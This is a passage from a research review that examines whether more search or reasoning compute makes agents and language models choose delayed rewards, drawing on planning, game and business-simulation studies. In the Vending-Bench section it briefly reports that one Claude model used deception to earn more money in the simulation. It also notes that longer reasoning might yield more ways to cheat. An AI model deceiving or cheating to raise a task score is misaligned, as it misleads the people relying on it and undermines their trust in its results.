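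Even in training, shallow search was usually enough. Hamrick and colleagues limited the search to 1, 2, 3 or 5 steps, or left it unlimited, while keeping the number of simulations the same, then measured how well the network played without searching. The limit made little difference in most tasks. Deeper search helped in Go, Sokoban, Acrobot and Ms. Pac-Man, but two steps were enough for reasonable play even in Go and Sokoban.

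The choice between X, which pays 3 at step 1, and Y, which pays 10 at step 4, shows how a two-step search can teach an agent about rewards much further away. Suppose that the agent does not discount, that its value estimates all start at zero, and that it sometimes tries Y during training. From the situation two steps along Y, a two-step search finds the 10, so the agent learns to value that situation at 10. Later, a two-step search from the start reaches that situation and uses the new estimate. Y now scores 10 and the agent picks it. After more training, the network prefers Y without any search. (MuZero's training also uses the rewards of whole stretches of real play, which can carry the information back faster.)

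If training has already stored distant consequences in an agent's learned value estimates and preferred moves, searching deeper will barely change its choices. The resulting flat response curve is not evidence that the agent is impatient or short-sighted.

The Sokoban results support the same conclusion. A network without memory, which therefore cannot use thinking steps, still had an internal plan. A probe predicted its moves 50 steps ahead with about 80% accuracy. For the recurrent network, the benefit of thinking steps on medium levels peaked early in training, then slowly declined while the network kept improving. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect it learned better rules of thumb for when to think.

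MuZero's gains may also be small because the tasks require little foresight. Hamrick and colleagues suspect that many popular test environments do not require sophisticated reasoning. The low score of the one-step version suggests that looking ahead matters in some tasks, but that version also learned from poorer experience, which may also explain its low score.

If learned estimates make search unnecessary, search should help more where those estimates are unreliable. The researchers tested this in Pac-Man mazes the agent had not seen in training. With the learned model, up to 125 simulations produced only very slight gains. But the model may also have been unreliable in the new mazes, and search cannot correct poor estimates if its simulations are inaccurate.

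All these figures are scores. A high score in Sokoban requires giving up some quick points, so it is some evidence of longer-term choice. In a task such as making a simulated cheetah run, early and late rewards may seldom conflict, and a higher score could come from better coordination.

### Newer results with more search

In board games, extra search continues to improve play. Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Time to Think*, used agents modelled on AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, which searches with the exact rules of the game. They played copies of the same agent against each other with different numbers of simulations per move, counting a win as 1. In Go on a small board, a copy's average score against the others rose from 0.31 with 16 simulations to 0.78 with 96. In Hex, a game of connecting opposite sides of a board, it rose from 0.34 with 2 simulations to 0.71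 with 128.

These agents won more, but the study did not record whether they sacrificed an early advantage for a later one. Neither game has an intermediate reward that a player might stop early to take. The extra simulations may have helped the agents find better replies one move ahead.

The study's main experiment used games that keep running while the agent searches. A small additional network set how long the agent searched at each point. In Tetris, it set the shortest search on nearly empty boards and often a much longer one on crowded boards. The agent scored 45.6, compared with 27.6 for the best fixed search time, though both searched the same amount per unit of game time. Extra compute evidently matters for some decisions and hardly at all for others, so an average over a whole game can hide a large effect on the few decisions where early and late rewards conflict.

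Real-time games are a poor test of foresight because an agent that thinks longer also acts later. In Snake, the best fixed setting was the shortest search. This does not show that deeper search chose worse moves, since the snake had moved by the time the search finished. The Sokoban experiment avoids this problem by freezing the board.

### Matching the depth of search to the depth of the problem

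*AquaMend* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the experiment recommended on theoretical grounds, in which the researcher varies both how far ahead an agent can look and how far ahead it needs to look. AquaMend is a method for robots whose information may be out of date. For example, a robot's measurements of how full several cups are may be wrong if someone has since added water. The robot can measure again, undo some of its work, or carry on.

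The depth experiment reduces this to small abstract problems. The planner has three to six beliefs and knows that exactly one is false. Checking a belief costs about 0.55 to 0.8, depending on the problem. Correcting the false belief costs about 2, and leaving it uncorrected costs 4. With six beliefs, the planner may need five checks to be sure which is false.

A single check does not pay for itself. With six beliefs, it costs 0.55 and has a one-in-six chance of finding the error. If the planner looks no further than that check, its expected cost is

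0.55 + 1/6 × 2 + 5/6 × 4 ≈ 4.2,

which is worse than accepting the loss of 4 straight away. But a planner that can see the whole sequence knows that each failed check narrows the search and makes the next one more valuable. Its expected cost in the experiment was 3.75, so it starts checking.

The table shows how often each planner found and corrected the false belief. The planners have the same costs and the same accurate information, and none discounts later costs.

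| Checks needed at most | Looks 1 check ahead | Looks 2 ahead | Looks 3 ahead | Plans the whole sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 40% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Planners that look two or three checks ahead always succeed when the problem needs that many. On longer problems, they stop and accept the loss. The required depth therefore grows with the length of the problem, as expected if the search limit prevents the longer-term choice. Planners one check short sometimes succeed too (the 80%, 60% and 40% figures), probably because small random differences in costs made an early check worthwhile on its own.

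This experiment directly records whether the planner accepts a small loss now to avoid a larger one. It is highly artificial, because Liu and colleagues chose the losses to make isolated checks unattractive and long sequences worthwhile. The planners have no learned value estimates that could make up for a short search. The result confirms that the test works when its assumptions hold, but it doesn't show how often trained agents satisfy them.

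The same paper also compared planners on a separate benchmark of 4,600 simulated recovery problems. Looking two checks ahead instead of one changed the cost in only a single case. Both planners succeeded 97.6% of the time, so looking further ahead had little room to help. Testing on that benchmark alone would have shown almost nothing about the planners' limits.

A curve can also look flat because the experiment stops too soon. On the problems with six beliefs, looking three checks ahead instead of one raised the median decision time from 12.6 to 44.9 milliseconds, but the planner still never started checking. When it planned the whole sequence, which took 54.1 milliseconds, it always started.

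## Does more reasoning make language models choose for the longer term?

Liu and colleagues set the exact number of checks their planner looked ahead. An experimenter can set a language model's effort level or token cap, but then has to find out how the model used the extra tokens. Higher effort usually improves a model's play in games, but there is little evidence so far that this is because the model looks further ahead. Several studies have found models that describe a later consequence in writing and then ignore it when they act.

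*Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) tested two small models, GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini, at tic-tac-toe against an opponent that always plays optimally. GPT-5 nano's share of optimal moves rose from 73% at low reasoning effort to 84% at medium and 88% at high, while GPT-5 mini's rose from 76% to 89% to 92%. Whether a tic-tac-toe move is optimal depends on what follows it, so in that sense the models chose better for the longer term. But they could have improved without looking further ahead, for instance by noticing more often that the opponent already had two in a row.

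### Four-in-a-row at two levels of effort

Chen and colleagues studied models playing four-in-a-row and examined their written reasoning as well as their moves, which gives more evidence about the cause. The tournament had 27 entrants, some of them the same model at two effort levels. Each pair played four games, 1,404 in all. Thirteen entrants, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, return only summaries of their reasoning, so search trees were extracted automatically from the reasoning of the other 14, over 9,696 turns. To check these trees, a person transcribed 140 of the texts by hand. The automatic and hand-made trees had the same maximum depth in 98.6% of cases and were identical in 75%.

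One model with readable reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, entered at both medium and high effort. At high effort it wrote more, produced larger trees, and won more games. The weights were the same, so this is good evidence that effort improves play. It is weaker evidence that effort improves foresight, because a tree can be larger without being deeper.

Chen and colleagues compared the models with one another to find out whether depth or breadth mattered. The models' trees had an average maximum depth of 1.78 plies, compared with four to six for people. In a regression that predicted win rate from depth and breadth, models that considered more first moves won more (coefficient 0.075, p = 0.0025), while depth made no detectable difference (−0.015, p = 0.82).

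This regression has only a handful of data points, so it could easily miss a real effect of depth. The models also differ in training as well as in how they search, and depth and breadth tended to rise together. The comparison with people is rough too, because researchers inferred human depths from moves but read the models' depths from their text, and a model may foresee something it never writes down.

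### Moves that ignore the deeper lines

Chen and colleagues then tested how a tree is used to choose a move. They used four versions of a formula that scores a board position by counting patterns, such as two or three pieces in a row for either side, and measuring how close the pieces are to the centre. Each version uses the tree differently.

- The no-tree version ignores the written reasoning and scores every legal move by the position it immediately produces.
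- The myopic version does the same, but only for the moves that the model considered in writing.
- The full-tree version scores the last position in each written line and carries the values back to the first move, assuming that each side picks its best option.
- The discount version mixes the last two. The value of a position is (1 − w) × its own score + w × the value carried back from the moves that follow, where w is whatever number between 0 and 1 best fits the model's actual moves.

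The myopic version predicted moves better than the full-tree version for all 13 models that had enough data. On turns where the two disagreed, the myopic version alone was right 1,236 times and the full-tree version alone 512 times. In the discount version, w was near zero for every model. To check that the method could detect deep planning, the researchers simulated myopic and full-tree players from each model's trees. The method identified both kinds correctly for 12 of the 13 models.

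"Myopic" slightly overstates the result. An opponent's three in a row is dangerous because of what the opponent will do next, so a formula that counts such patterns already includes some foresight. It works like a crude learned value estimate. The models that gave more weight to their opponents' threats also won more.

In a second analysis, Chen and colleagues replaced the patterns with more general counts of each side's pieces in every line of four squares. The fitted weight w was zero for 10 of the 13 models. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.44 at medium reasoning effort and 0.21 at high effort, so the model's choices seemed to depend less on its deeper lines when it reasoned more.

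An invented example shows what such a change would mean. One move leads to a position worth 5, but the opponent's reply lowers its value to −5. Another leads to a position worth 2 both before and after the reply. With w = 0.44, the first move is worth 0.56 × 5 − 0.44 × 5 = 0.6, so the model chooses the second. With w = 0.21, the first move is worth 2.9, so the model chooses it and ends up in a position worth −5.

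Each of these is a single estimate, and both were close to zero with the original patterns, so they don't establish that effort made the model more short-sighted. But they also don't support the idea that the extra wins came from a longer planning horizon.

It makes little sense to interpret a low fitted w as impatience here, although it resembles steep discounting. Four-in-a-row gives no reward until the game ends, so an impatient player has no earlier reward to prefer.

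### Cutting out parts of the reasoning

A good fit does not prove that the deeper lines had no influence, so Chen and colleagues also edited the reasoning of three models. They deleted some paragraphs, gave the rest back to the model and had it choose a move without further reasoning. They always deleted the final decision so that the model could not copy it. The table shows how often each model's move changed.

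| Text the model still had | Edits to the chosen move's branch | Edits to the largest rejected branch |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except the whole branch | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| As above, plus the branch's first-step paragraphs | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| As above, plus deeper paragraphs | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

Deleting only the final decision changed the move in at most 2.1% of turns, but deleting the discussion of the chosen move often changed it, so the written reasoning clearly matters. Nearly all of that effect came from the first-step paragraphs. Restoring the deeper paragraphs as well lowered the rate of changed moves by at most another 2.1 percentage points.

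This argument has a gap, because a paragraph counts as first-step if the only moves it simulates are the model's own next moves. Suppose a model works through five plies and then writes, in a new paragraph, that the move looks strong. That verdict mentions only the first move, so the experiment would restore it with the other first-step paragraphs, giving the model the conclusion of its deep search without the steps. Chen and colleagues' labels include a category for such verdicts, so a repeat of the experiment could leave them out. If the moves then changed much more often than in the original experiment, that would show that the deeper lines had mattered.

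The fitted formulas are separate evidence for the short-sighted interpretation because they use the board positions, not the wording. But a formula that judges distant positions badly will also make deep search look useless, and the second set of patterns only partly addresses this problem.

Chen and colleagues suggest that ignoring distant forecasts may even be sensible. If a model often gets the board wrong three moves ahead, it may do better to rely on the current position. Gabaix and Laibson's noisy forecaster similarly gives little weight to an unreliable simulation. Chen and colleagues also suggest that the models can't carry values back through a long text. Giving a model a correct analysis of the deeper lines would help separate these explanations. If the model had ignored those lines only because its own forecasts were unreliable, it should use the analysis, provided it accepted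 it as correct, whereas a model that couldn't carry the values back would still ignore it.

All of this evidence comes from one game and from models released in 2025 or earlier. Much stronger models have replaced them, so the figure of 1.78 plies should not be used as an estimate of what language models can do now.

### Traps in a knowledge graph

In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested first choices more directly. Their agents answered questions by moving through a knowledge graph, a network of facts in which a link labelled "directed by" might connect a film to a person. To find out where a film's director was born, an agent follows one link to the director and another to the birthplace. Each question came with a part of the graph that contained a route to the answer. They also built trap items, in which the link with the best immediate score leads to a worse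 part of the graph.

The paper that introduces FLARE compares four ways of choosing a link, using the same model and scoring for each. The single-step agent follows the link with the highest score. Beam search keeps several of the best-scoring partial routes, so it searches more widely but looks no further ahead. The lookahead agent simulates some steps beyond each link before it chooses. FLARE uses Monte Carlo tree search to simulate routes three steps deep. A language model compares whole routes, and FLARE uses those judgements to re-evaluate the first link. It then takes one step and plans again.

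| Outcome | Single step | Beam search | Lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took the trap at the first step | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Average step at which the first error came | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Recovered after that error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

Simulating the future more than halved the rate of falling into traps, while widening the search raised it. When the researchers forced every agent to take a correct first link, the methods did equally well, and when they forced the trap, all of them failed, so the methods differed mainly in their first choice. Beam search still beat the single-step agent on the harder of the two question sets used for the diagnosis, answering 63.3% of questions correctly on average, compared with 59.8%.

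Wang and colleagues also plotted accuracy against the number of tokens used. With more tokens, the single-step agent barely improved, and beam search and lookahead soon levelled off, while FLARE kept improving. The single-step agent's curve is flat because its procedure never looks past the next link, however many tokens it uses, and not because the agent is impatient.

The paper supports these results with proofs. Suppose a beam search keeps the B best partial routes. We can design a task with B + 1 decoy actions that score 1 and lead nowhere, and one good action that scores 0 now and brings a reward of M at the next step. The decoys fill the beam, and the search drops the good action before reaching the reward, however large M is. An agent that also simulates the next step finds M and takes the good action. Wang and colleagues call this one-step lookahead, but it is a search depth of two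 as defined earlier, because the agent counts the rewards of two steps.

These proofs concern the worst case. The decoys outnumber the places in the beam only because the task's designer knew B in advance, and a wide enough beam would solve that particular task. Lookahead has a similar weakness. In a task of H steps, an agent that looks k steps ahead can lose at least

R × ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋,

where R is the largest reward available at any one step and the half-brackets mean rounding down. With 13 steps and rewards of up to 10, that is 40 for an agent that looks two steps ahead and 20 for one that looks five ahead. The rewards in this proof lie just beyond the agent's reach each time.

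A bigger problem is how the paper defines "reasoning". Its reasoning agent picks each action by a score for that step alone, and the paper does not assume that the score reflects anything that comes later. But a language model can write about step 4 before it scores step 1. If its scores accurately estimated long-run value, always choosing the highest-scoring action would be the far-sighted policy. So the proofs show that choosing by a short-sighted score can go badly wrong, which is a narrower claim than the one in the title.

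One of the paper's results supports this. In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, an agent trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting succeeded 77.4% of the time. Another agent succeeded 77.8% of the time with FLARE and 61.3% without it. Training had apparently given the first agent most of the benefit that explicit search gave the second. The main diagnosis also used a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. FLARE helped GPT-4o as well, but that model dates from 2024, and the trap rates are weak evidence about current reasoning models.

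Searching more widely worked better in the web agent that Koh and colleagues built on GPT-4o in 2024, where considering two more candidate actions helped about as much as looking four steps further ahead. Their agent scored each page by whether it seemed to be on the way to success, which is already a guess about the future. Considering more options with scores like these gives the agent more chances to find a good one, but if the scores favour traps, it may only find more traps.

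Longer plans also don't have to require more computation. *Spatial Reasoning in LLM Game Agents* (2026) set the planning horizon of a small model, Qwen3-8B, to 1, 5 or 10 steps. As the horizon grew, the model's win rate rose from 33% to 39% to 54%, while its average time per step fell from 62 to 21 seconds, probably because it planned several moves at once. An experiment that varied only thinking time would have missed this effect of the planning horizon.

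### What a model knows before it writes

Limiting a model's written reasoning tests its foresight only if the model needs to write in order to look ahead. If it has already worked everything out internally before the first word, the limit would change little. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, looked for such hidden plans. At each point in a model's written reasoning, they used a probe to predict from its internal activity what would come later, including the next words, the final answer and the total length.

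On problems that need several steps, the probes could read the final answer only near the end, after the model had done the relevant calculation. Earlier activity sometimes contained a rough hint of the answer, but it was less accurate than the model's answer without reasoning. Predictions of upcoming words got worse quickly with distance, and the probes could not reliably predict how long the reasoning would be. By contrast, a probe could read the Sokoban network's box moves 50 steps in advance.

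The study measures these distances in text, not in time. A model can mention a payoff ten years away in its next sentence, so the study doesn't show that language models ignore distant rewards. It does support the reasoning behind using token caps to test foresight. If a model works out a multi-step consequence only by writing, a tight cap should remove that foresight and a looser cap should restore it.

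Xu and colleagues used the early hints to pick out easy questions and let the model skip its reasoning on 16.2% of one set of common-sense questions and 12.4% of a set of exam questions, with almost no loss of accuracy. An experimenter could use the same hints to leave out items that are too easy to test foresight.

### Running a company for 500 days, or 50

In long business simulations, early spending often pays off weeks later. In *CEO-BENCH*, Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) had 16 models run a simulated software company for 500 days. Each model started with $1 million and no customers, and was scored on its cash on the last day. Advertising and product development cost money immediately, but the revenue from them came later and depended on customers' hidden preferences.

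Each model had three runs. In their best runs, Claude Fable 5 ended with $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million. The other 13 models finished below the starting $1 million or went bankrupt. A simple program with fixed prices and a few rules ended with $15.8 million. The researchers had chosen its settings by trying many combinations.

A shorter version of the test casts doubt on the idea that most of the models gave too little weight to the distant future. The researchers told the models to maximise their cash after 50 days instead of 500, and still no model finished above its starting balance. If a model discounted money by 1% for each day of delay, cash on day 500 would count for less than 1% of its face value, but cash on day 50 would count for about 60%. Shortening the period should therefore have helped a good deal if mild discounting were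 the main problem.

The scoring gives a second reason for doubt. When only the final balance counts, discounting shrinks every strategy's payoff by the same factor and does not change their ranking. Impatience could affect the model's choices only if the model also valued something earlier, such as a healthy balance along the way.

The 50-day result is also ambiguous. A company without customers may not earn back its first investments in 50 days, in which case the best plan is to spend as little as possible and finish slightly below $1 million. A model that invested heavily anyway would be ignoring the deadline, which is nearly the opposite of impatience.

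*CEO-BENCH* also has some evidence on foresight, because the models had to forecast their cash four weeks ahead in every simulated week. In the first month, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than three of the weakest models. This is consistent with poor forecasts causing the poor results, but stronger models are better at most things, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of forecasting.

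Every model ran at its maximum effort, so the results don't show how choices change with the amount of reasoning. The closest evidence comes from changing the software around the model. When Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran inside the coding programs Claude Code and Codex, they took far fewer turns per simulated day and made less money. Too little reasoning may explain this, but the researchers suspect the cause was the programs' built-in instructions, which were written for programmers.

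### Forecasts that models don't act on

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) compared what models predicted with what they did. In its simulation, SMB Bench, a model buys produce for a wholesaler for 90 days. It starts a new conversation each morning with only its notes and the business records. If it buys too little, restaurants that don't get their full order gradually order less, and the loss builds up over weeks.

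The 16 models tested included some of the newest available in November 2026. Three of them, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, earned more on average than a fixed buying rule. None matched a scripted program based on wholesalers' practice.

The researchers examined nine of the models more closely. In 136 cases, a model wrote a numerical forecast of demand for a product, and in 107 of those (78.7%) it then stocked less than 60% of its own forecast. The researchers also studied 50 cases in which GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol had run short of a product and noted that it should order more. The models raised their orders in only eight. When the researchers restored the earlier state of the business and placed the orders that the notes called for, the value of the quarter rose by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales, so the forecasts were evidently good enough to follow.

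The slow loss of customers, which could occur in 323 of the simulated quarters, showed the same gap. In 69 of them, the model wrote that orders were falling because of its own short deliveries, and in 12 of those 69 it protected all six restaurants within three days of writing this. The model never recorded the link in the other 254, although in some of these it had protected its customers from the start and had little to notice.

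In these cases, the models may have failed to connect a note with the next order, much as the four-in-a-row players failed to use their deeper lines. Limited foresight doesn't fit well, because the model had the forecast. Impatience doesn't fit well either. An impatient buyer would also understock, since stock costs money now and brings in revenue later, but fresh produce sells within days or weeks, and only a very steep time preference would matter over so short a delay.

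Training can close part of this gap without improving the forecasts. Bansal and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, by having it continue from saved points in other models' runs and rewarding it for finishing with more profit than they did. In an unfamiliar business, the trained model recognised the effects of empty shelves about as often as before (85.6% compared with 84.7%), but it withdrew protection from customers 1.0 times per quarter instead of 5.8. The estimated profit gain was $1,489 with a standard error of $1,133, so it is uncertain whether profits improved.

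Researchers could also use the same saved points to test the effect of compute. Because they can restore any morning exactly, they could give identical copies of a model the same notes and records but different reasoning budgets. If the orders moved closer to the written forecasts as the budget rose, extra reasoning would be helping the model act on its foresight, whereas more accurate forecasts would mean it was improving the foresight itself.

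### Changing effort in long tasks

Researchers have varied effort in one long business simulation, with mixed results. In Vending-Bench 2, a benchmark by Andon Labs, a model runs a vending machine business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that each model manages stock, prices and suppliers for a simulated year, and that its score is averaged over five runs. According to *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better at "High" effort than at the higher "Max" setting. Claude Fable 5 earned roughly the same at every effort level, always well below the older Claude Opus 4.7.

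These curves are not evidence that extra reasoning shortened any model's planning horizon. In *CEO-BENCH*, Claude Fable 5 ended its best run with $12.6 million and Claude Opus 4.7 with $71,000, so their order was reversed. Vending-Bench scores also depend on tactics that have little to do with foresight. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 had used deception to make more money, and that Claude Opus 4.8 performed worse but behaved better. A model that reasons longer might find more ways to cheat or more reasons not to, and either would change its score.

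Current models usually do better with more reasoning effort on long tasks that don't involve running a business. On *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of data work in large organisations, every increase in effort raised the scores of the GPT-6 and Claude models, and the step from high to extra-high added between 1.9 and 11.5 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash rose from 18.3 at low effort to 26.9 at medium, then slipped to 26.2. Averages like these can hide losses on individual tasks. Sun and colleagues found that models sometimes fail tasks at higher effort that they solve at lower effort.

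More reasoning can also reduce wasted searching. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), agents tend to search exhaustively even when their own map shows the next step. With more reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro finished all 20 of its five-task episodes instead of 11. None of these tests offers an early reward that the agent has to turn down, so we can't tell from higher scores whether the models became more willing to wait.

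*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) had GPT-5.2 negotiate supply-chain deals in 720 runs at low, medium and high reasoning effort, with each round of delay reducing a deal's value. Every run ended in a deal. As effort rose, the average number of rounds fell from 2.95 to 2.68 to 2.53, and the share of the possible gains that the two sides achieved, after accounting for delay, rose from 70.7% to 76.9% to 78.5%. The improvement was not significant without accounting for delay, so the extra reasoning helped mainly by shortening the negotiations.

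Settling early was the far-sighted choice here, so the shorter negotiations do not indicate impatience. The model may have foreseen what it would lose in further rounds, or it may just have made offers that the other side was readier to accept. Asking a separate copy of the model, at each effort level, to predict the loss from another round would help distinguish these explanations.

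## Why does extra compute stop helping?

Every response curve stops rising at some level of compute, called its ceiling. An agent that still takes the early reward there may foresee enough and prefer the near term, but there are other possible reasons for the curve to flatten. The task may need no more depth, scores may already be at their maximum, or the agent's forecasts may be wrong in ways that more computation can't correct. The agent may also misjudge the value of the states where its simulations end, spend the extra compute on breadth or repetition, or ignore what it foresees. Some of these problems can make the curve fall.

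### Nothing more to gain

Looking further ahead stops helping once the agent has considered everything relevant to its decision. *How long is long enough?* (2024) defines this point for batteries that buy and sell electricity. A planning horizon is a "forecast horizon" if the best decisions for the present period remain best whatever prices are after the horizon ends. For example, if a battery should be empty by tonight regardless of what happens tomorrow, tomorrow's prices can't affect what it should do this morning. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) uses a looser measure, the length beyond which more information about the future adds no profit. If an agent's results stop improving past that length, this is not evidence that it is impatient or has short foresight.

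A well-made trap item avoids this ambiguity because its designer knows that the later reward is the better choice and when it arrives. General benchmarks lack this guarantee, and strong models may have little room to improve on them. On the easier tasks in *BeyondBench* (2025), GPT-5 and o3 gained at most 3 percentage points from more reasoning because they already scored about 97%. GPT-5-nano rose from 52% with minimal reasoning to 96% with high reasoning.

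The agent may also leave the extra compute unused. *From Where Things Are to What They Are For* (2026) tested models on questions about the layout of spaces and the use of objects. Gemini-2.5-Pro stopped improving at about 2,000 tokens because it didn't reason for longer than that, even when it was allowed to.

An experiment can miss the effect of extra compute if it only tests high token caps. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested six models that normally have up to 256,000 tokens, with caps between 1,000 and 32,000. Accuracy on maths problems fell substantially as the caps tightened, though it tended to fall less for models that normally wrote less. An experiment whose lowest cap was 64,000 tokens might have found almost no effect.

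### Errors that averaging cannot remove

Gabaix and Laibson's patient forecaster can average away its errors if they are independent. But an agent's simulations often share errors because they rely on the same model of the world and the same training. The example below is again an illustration based on Gabaix and Laibson's model.

A perfectly patient agent chooses between 10 now and 14 after 20 steps. Its prior mean is zero, and the noise in one simulation has twice the variance of the prior, so αt = 2. If the errors of any two simulations have a correlation of ρ, averaging n simulations leaves a fraction ρ + (1 − ρ)/n of the noise variance. The weight on the later reward is then

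1 / (1 + αt × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]).

With a correlation of 0.25, the weight rises from 0.33 and levels off at 1/(1 + 0.5) = 0.67 as the agent runs more simulations. The table shows the average value that three agents place on the later reward.

| Simulations | Patient, independent errors | Patient, correlation of 0.25 | Perfect foresight, true discount of 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 9.3 |
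| 4 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| 10 | 11.7 | 8.5 | 9.3 |
| 100 | 13.7 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| No limit | 14.0 | 9.3 | 9.3 |

With independent errors, the agent on average prefers to wait once it runs more than five simulations, but with correlated errors, its average estimate of the later reward never reaches 10. It ends up valuing that reward exactly as an impatient agent with perfect foresight and a discount of 0.67 over the whole delay would.

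Individual choices can still differ from the average. With a prior standard deviation of 10 and unlimited simulations, the patient agent would wait on about 44% of items like this one, because the shared error sometimes makes the later reward look better than it is. But an impatient agent with enough randomness in its choices would wait just as often.

Giving both agents an accurate forecast separates them. If the patient agent believes the forecast that the later reward is 14, it values the reward at 14 and waits. The impatient agent still values it at 9.3 and takes the 10. If an agent switches to waiting, poor forecasts were holding it back, but it may still discount later rewards. An agent with a true discount of 0.8 would also switch, because it values the 14 at 11.2.

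The example assumes that the agent knows its errors overlap. An agent that wrongly treated them as independent would eventually trust its simulations completely. Its estimates would be right on average across items, but each would be off by an amount that more simulation would not reduce.

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) found something similar in trained agents. They compared the values MuZero assigned to simulated positions with those it assigned to the real positions. In Go, averaging the values of 15 or 30 successive positions made the error much smaller, probably because some values were too high and others too low. In Pong, averaging made no significant difference, which suggests that the errors were consistently in one direction.

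### When a shorter horizon works better

Even a perfectly patient agent can do better with a lower discount factor if its model of the world is inaccurate, because fewer plans can then come out as best. Jiang and colleagues treat this as overfitting, or learning accidental patterns in limited data. A problem with 10 situations and 2 actions has 1,024 possible plans, and the number that can come out as best can grow from 1 when the discount factor is zero to at least 256 when it is close to 1.

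Jiang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the resulting loss. If γ is the discount factor used for planning and Γ is the one that defines success, then with high probability

loss ≤ R(Γ − γ) / [(1 − Γ)(1 − γ)] + 2R / (1 − γ)² × √(log K / 2n),

where R is the largest possible reward, n is the number of times the agent has observed each action in each situation, and K grows with the number of plans that could come out as best. The first term is the cost of giving later rewards too little weight, and it vanishes as γ approaches Γ. The second is the cost of errors in the model. More data reduces it, but planning further ahead increases it steeply, since 1/(1 − γ)² is 4 when γ is 0.5 and 10,000 when γ is 0.99. An intermediate γ therefore gives the lowest limit.

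The limit is loose, but the experiments are consistent with it. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with a true discount factor of 0.99 and gave the planner between 5 and 50 short records of experience. The best discount factor for planning rose with the amount of data, but on average it stayed below about 0.65, so planning worked best when it gave later rewards much less weight than the true factor does.

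Searching deeper also stops helping past a certain point. Jiang and colleagues tested Monte Carlo tree search on RockSample, a benchmark in which a simulated rover looks for valuable rocks. For any fixed number of simulations, an intermediate depth earned the most reward, and the best depth increased as the number of simulations rose from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000. The simulator was accurate here, so the errors came from having too few simulations to explore a deep tree. Increasing depth alone may therefore make an agent choose worse, even when increasing both depth and the number of simulations would improve its foresight.

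More data can also help distinguish a poor model from a true time preference. If *HaM-World*'s planner did worse at 20 steps because its model was inaccurate, its best horizon should get longer as the model improves. A true time preference would not change with the model's accuracy.

### The horizon effect

A search can simulate every step correctly and still go wrong because of where it stops. Berliner called this the horizon effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973) and gave several worked examples in *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974).

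In one chess position, Black's pawns are about to trap White's bishop, and White can't save it. A program playing White searches three plies ahead, and after that considers only captures. It finds that if the bishop retreats, a pawn advance will trap it. But White can first push a pawn to attack a knight. Black takes the pawn, White retreats the bishop, and the search ends just before the advance that traps it. The program therefore scores the bishop as saved and only a pawn as lost. On its next turn, the search reaches the threat again, and the program may give up a rook for a bishop to postpone it. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row, turning a strong position into a hopeless one.

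In another example, White can force a pawn through to become a queen after two preparatory bishop moves. It can also advance the pawn at once, but Black then has to give up only a knight for it. A three-ply search reaches only this smaller gain, so the program advances the pawn and loses the chance of the larger one. The program compares only outcomes within its horizon, which makes its choice look impatient.

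Searching a little deeper doesn't reliably solve the problem. Some programs extended their most promising line by two plies, which revealed threats one move away but not those that needed two or more. If delaying moves are available, a program may find one that pushes the loss just past its new depth limit. Its response curve could then stay flat over several depths, even though a much deeper search, or a better way of scoring unsettled positions, would change its choice. Berliner's own program applied the same rules throughout the search instead of considering only captures near the end.

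### When deeper search picks worse moves

In some games, deeper search makes choices worse on average. Minimax search assumes that each side plays its best move. *Minimax Pathology and Real Number Minimax Model* (2004) credits Don Beal with first observing that this method can amplify errors in the scores of the positions where the search stops. Nau demonstrated an infinite class of games with this problem in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, and according to Nau (1983) it arises with many ways of scoring those positions.

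A small example shows how the error grows. Suppose a program misjudges each final position 10% of the time, and both of its moves lose. It will wrongly expect to win if it misjudges at least one of the two resulting positions. If the errors are independent, the chance of that is 1 − 0.9², or 19%, nearly twice the error rate for a single final position.

Deeper search rarely makes play worse in ordinary games. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) notes that game programs generally play better when they search deeper, and finds that a more suitable model of the scoring errors no longer predicts the opposite. One reason may be that neighbouring positions in real games tend to have similar values, whereas many of the artificial games assign each position's value independently.

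More search can also make Monte Carlo tree search choose worse moves. In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) built artificial two-player games in which they could set how often a suboptimal move throws away a win. When every suboptimal move threw away a win, more search led to worse first moves under all the other settings they tried. The effect almost disappeared when only half of those moves did.

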